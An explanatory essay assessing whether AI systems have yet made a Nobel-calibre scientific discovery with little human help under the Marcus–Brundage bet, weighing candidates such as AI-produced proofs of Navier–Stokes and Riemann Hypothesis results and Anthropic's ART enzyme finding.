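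Human involvement can come at any stage, from choosing the question to explaining the result. Someone who only asks an AI system to solve a famous problem contributes little to the solution, while an expert who tells it which of twenty approaches is promising contributes much more. Marcus and Brundage kept robotics out of the bet, so an AI system probably shouldn't fail because a technician carried out the laboratory experiments it designed.

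### Decades for the Nobel committees, months for the judges

Alfred Nobel's will asked for prizes for work done in the preceding year, but the committees usually wait much longer. Santo Fortunato and colleagues published measurements of these delays in *Nature* in 2014. Before 1940, only 11 percent of physics prizes, 15 percent of chemistry prizes and 24 percent of medicine prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery. From 1985, the shares were 60, 52 and 45 percent.

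| Work | Year of the work | Nobel Prize | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Penrose's theorem on black holes | 1965 | 2020 | 55 years |
| Prediction of the Higgs boson | 1964 | 2013 | 49 years |
| CRISPR gene editing | 2012 | 2020 | 8 years |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years |
| Detection of gravitational waves | 2015 | 2017 | 2 years |

Nominations for the 2027 prizes close at the end of January 2027, eleven months before the bet's deadline. A discovery made later that year can't win until October 2028, and the bet's judges will probably have finished by then. The science prizes also go only to people, so the judges can't decide the bet by waiting for an AI to win one.

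The delay gives scientists time to find mistakes, but they don't always find them before the prize is awarded. Johannes Fibiger received the 1926 medicine prize for reporting, thirteen years earlier, that a parasitic worm caused cancer in rats. Other researchers later showed that he was wrong.

### What the judges could use instead

Independent replication can rule out some claims quickly. In July 2023, a Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Within weeks, other laboratories had made samples and found good evidence that it wasn't. But replication doesn't show whether a correct result is important.

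The judges could ask specialists who nominate people for major prizes how important a discovery is. Even good specialists will sometimes be too impressed by something new. Suppose AI companies put forward 20 discoveries, none of which deserves a Nobel, and a panel has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving each one. If its mistakes are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that it approves at least one, which may be enough for Task 9.

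The judges could measure this weakness by having specialists assess the candidates alongside older discoveries. The specialists would read a short account of each discovery as it looked six months after publication, without names or later history. Some of the older discoveries would have gone on to win prizes, and others would have caused excitement and then faded. Specialists would recognise the most famous cases, so the judges should use obscure ones where they can. If the specialists couldn't tell the prizewinners from the discoveries that faded, their opinion of a six-month-old AI discovery would be worth little.

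### Would a great theorem count?

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize; the nearest equivalents are the Abel Prize and the Fields Medal. A strict judge could therefore exclude theorems. The judge could also argue that a proof isn't a scientific discovery because it isn't about the physical world.

It would be strange to reject a proof good enough for the Abel Prize because Nobel left mathematics out of his will. Marcus's word "caliber" refers to quality rather than eligibility, and Nobel Prizes have gone to mathematical work before. Roger Penrose received his for proving that, under general relativity, a star that collapses far enough must form a singularity, which the committee called a discovery about black holes. John Nash shared the 1994 economics prize largely for a theorem about games.

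Marcus could still reasonably object that a theorem in pure number theory is not a "scientific" discovery. The judges should decide whether pure mathematics counts before they look at the candidates, because nearly all the strong ones are mathematical.

### AlphaFold and the people who built it

AI has already contributed to a Nobel Prize. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures. Finding one structure by experiment can take years, and AlphaFold has predicted around 200 million.

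The discovery fails Task 9 because people did so much of the work. Hassabis, Jumper and their colleagues chose the problem, designed the neural network and decided how to train it. They trained it on well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined over decades. Organisers of a regular contest had also given them a reliable way to measure progress. AlphaFold did the one job they gave it extremely well. Even the reader of the bet who suggested AlphaFold for Task 9 noted that the human team had won the prize.

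In his 2024 essay, Marcus quoted the Berkeley professor Jennifer Listgarten, who argued that protein structure was perhaps the only challenge in biology, or even in all of science, that DeepMind could have tackled so successfully. She also thought that ChatGPT and its relatives would not soon become "virtual scientists". A general model that chose the protein problem itself, then designed and trained something like AlphaFold, would be a far better candidate than AlphaFold, even if the program it produced were identical.

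### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's resistance to motion, tends to smooth out irregularities, but nobody knew whether it always did so quickly enough to prevent a singularity.

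On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a singularity can form. The proof concerns a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, so its core shrinks and spins faster. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that a smooth external force drives the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. It states this one in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof.

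People seem to have done little after choosing the problems. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and put its new model to work on all six that were still open. Up to 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes at once, exchanging 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours. The Lean proof took another 17 hours.

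Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, may have helped unintentionally. They had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's programming assistant. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew much more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models. This matters for the bet because, if the model had learned the main idea from them, its proof would have involved a lot of human help.

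NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians mostly think the proof is right because the Lean code compiled. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In December, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reported that researchers had less confidence in this proof than in the later proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. So OpenAI has probably solved the problem, but its written explanation needs work.

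The cost is also a difficulty for Brundage. NPR estimated that, at OpenAI's public prices, the computing for this proof cost $6 million to $10 million and the whole attempt on the various problems cost $15 million to $20 million. The second range is a fairer measure of the cost of a discovery, because nobody knew in advance which problem would be solved. Prices would have to fall by a factor of 15 to 20 for such an attempt to cost $1 million, the figure in the bet's example. The judges can treat that figure loosely, but $20 million is hardly a modest cost.

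Buckmaster and Alpöge have since claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. They posted a 79-page paper on 20 November. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

### The October results

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from the same unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians now call the release "The Drop". According to The Next Web, the results include a special case of the Hodge conjecture (another Millennium problem) and a theorem about where the Riemann zeta function can't be zero. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

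Nobody has established how important most of the manuscripts are. A specialist who spent one week on each would need almost fourteen years to read them all. The number of results also counts for little toward Task 9, because several hundred good papers are not equivalent to one Nobel-level discovery.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which illustrate the same difficulty because some are famous and others interest only a few specialists. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved his unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes this as the first time an LLM had resolved even a "somewhat famous" problem. A high score on open Erdős problems would be strong evidence of mathematical skill, but a judge would still have to consider which problems the system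 had solved.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three larger results. One proves the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space is needed to rotate an infinitely thin needle. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. This disproof is perhaps the closest of OpenAI's results to a paradigm shift, because computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true and based other work on it. OpenAI published the AI's output for both results, but experts then had to work out what the results meant.

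The other result is closer to a Nobel subject. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November five outside physicists, on a committee convened by OpenAI, accepted the claim after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. The committee members said they did not claim to fully understand the AI's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which had not been released.

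Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem for the Clay Institute, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. The AI built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s, and Witten thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The proof is impressive work within an existing programme, so it is a poor example of a paradigm shift. Proving the mass gap, the harder half of the problem, might help explain why quarks bind together, but Witten guessed that such a proof was "pretty far off".

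### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, announced on 20 November, is the most famous result so far. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If they do, the count of prime numbers differs as little as possible from the standard estimate.

The checking was unusually thorough. Volunteers reported in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people had compiled the code and two separate tools had matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one, assuming ordinary set theory is sound.

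On the same day, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand the proof and no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The checks are a good answer to the second objection but not to the first. By December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

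Human involvement is the main problem for the bet. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that Claude supplied key steps, and that Alpöge admitted he wasn't yet expert in those parts. Claude may well have done most of the mathematics, but choosing the approach is one of the most valuable things an expert does, and it's hard to know whether Claude would have found that approach alone.

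It is also unclear whether the proof shifts a paradigm. Almost every mathematician already believed the hypothesis, and many had written papers that assumed it. They wanted a proof mainly because they expected it to contain new ideas. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prized such problems because a solution would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Early reviewers think one of the proof's core ideas is to extend methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of theorems about equations in finite number systems, to the ordinary integers. If that leads to much new mathematics during 2027, the judges will have better evidence of a paradigm shift than anyone has now.

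Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago compared the achievement to finding the right volume in a library that holds every possible book. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a rival proof, a 900-page draft written without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, a human could have proved the hypothesis without AI, but humans could also make most Nobel-level discoveries without it.

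The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should receive its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Those rules require a two-year wait after publication, so the institute won't decide in time for the judges.

### An enzyme system with no known function

The best candidate outside mathematics is much less advanced. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have short repeating pieces of DNA next to the genes for a known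 enzyme and a mystery protein. Anthropic named the system ART.

Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction and that the agents decided which leads to follow. People carried out all the experiments. If this account is right, a lenient judge would accept this much human involvement. But the account is the company's own, and other scientists hadn't reviewed the preprint when the company published it.

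The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude was first. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, which cites the *New York Times*, his team had studied the system for four years without publishing, and had used Anthropic's models in its research for three. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by itself or partly from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' input and that its biologists had no access to such records.

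Mestre's account means Claude probably wasn't the first to find the system, but it doesn't show that Claude copied anyone, because two groups can make the same discovery independently. A Stanford team had also described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows what ART does. Early experiments suggest that people might be able to program it, as they can CRISPR, and the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". But ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, when Japanese researchers reported its odd repeats. Twenty years later, experiments showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won the 2020 chemistry prize for turning it into a gene-editing tool. AI may help researchers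 make similar progress on ART in less time.

### Can AI run a whole research project?

Scientists seldom start with a problem as precise as a Millennium problem. They have to choose a question, notice when the evidence points elsewhere and decide when a result is worth reporting. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested some of these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

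Two projects are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. But the agents' job was easier than Task 9, because people had already chosen questions worth studying and the work only had to meet the standard of a good conference paper.

Earlier, in 2025, the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a conference workshop, and reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. This is an even lower standard, which many graduate students meet, so the result is little evidence that AI can do Nobel-level work.

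### How close is Task 9?

An optimist can point out that AI went from a somewhat famous Erdős problem to the Riemann Hypothesis in exactly six months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, had given only a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. OpenAI's agents needed little help with Navier–Stokes, and the Riemann proof has passed very strict checks. Brundage's side now needs a single result with both advantages, at a lower price, within a year.

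A sceptic can reply that all the major successes are in mathematics, where Lean rejects every faulty proof and the most famous questions are already written down. Listgarten thought protein structure was unusually well suited to AI, and mathematics may be too. Biologists have no program that can quickly verify a theory, and their experiments take months, so even a great hypothesis from the summer of 2027 might lack independent confirmation when the judges meet. AI has also not yet changed the questions scientists ask in any field, as a paradigm shift would.

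On a strict reading, AI hasn't passed Task 9, because no candidate discovery is at once scientific in the ordinary sense, paradigm-shifting and made by an AI system with little human help.

A lenient judge who counts mathematics could already call the Riemann proof Nobel-level, but would then have to decide whether Alpöge's guidance was a small contribution. It probably wasn't, since he used a specialist's knowledge to choose the approach. But if a model solves a comparable problem in 2027 after a one-sentence request, for about $1 million, that judge would find it hard to refuse the point. A judge who excludes mathematics has only ART to consider so far, and biologists first have to find out what it does.
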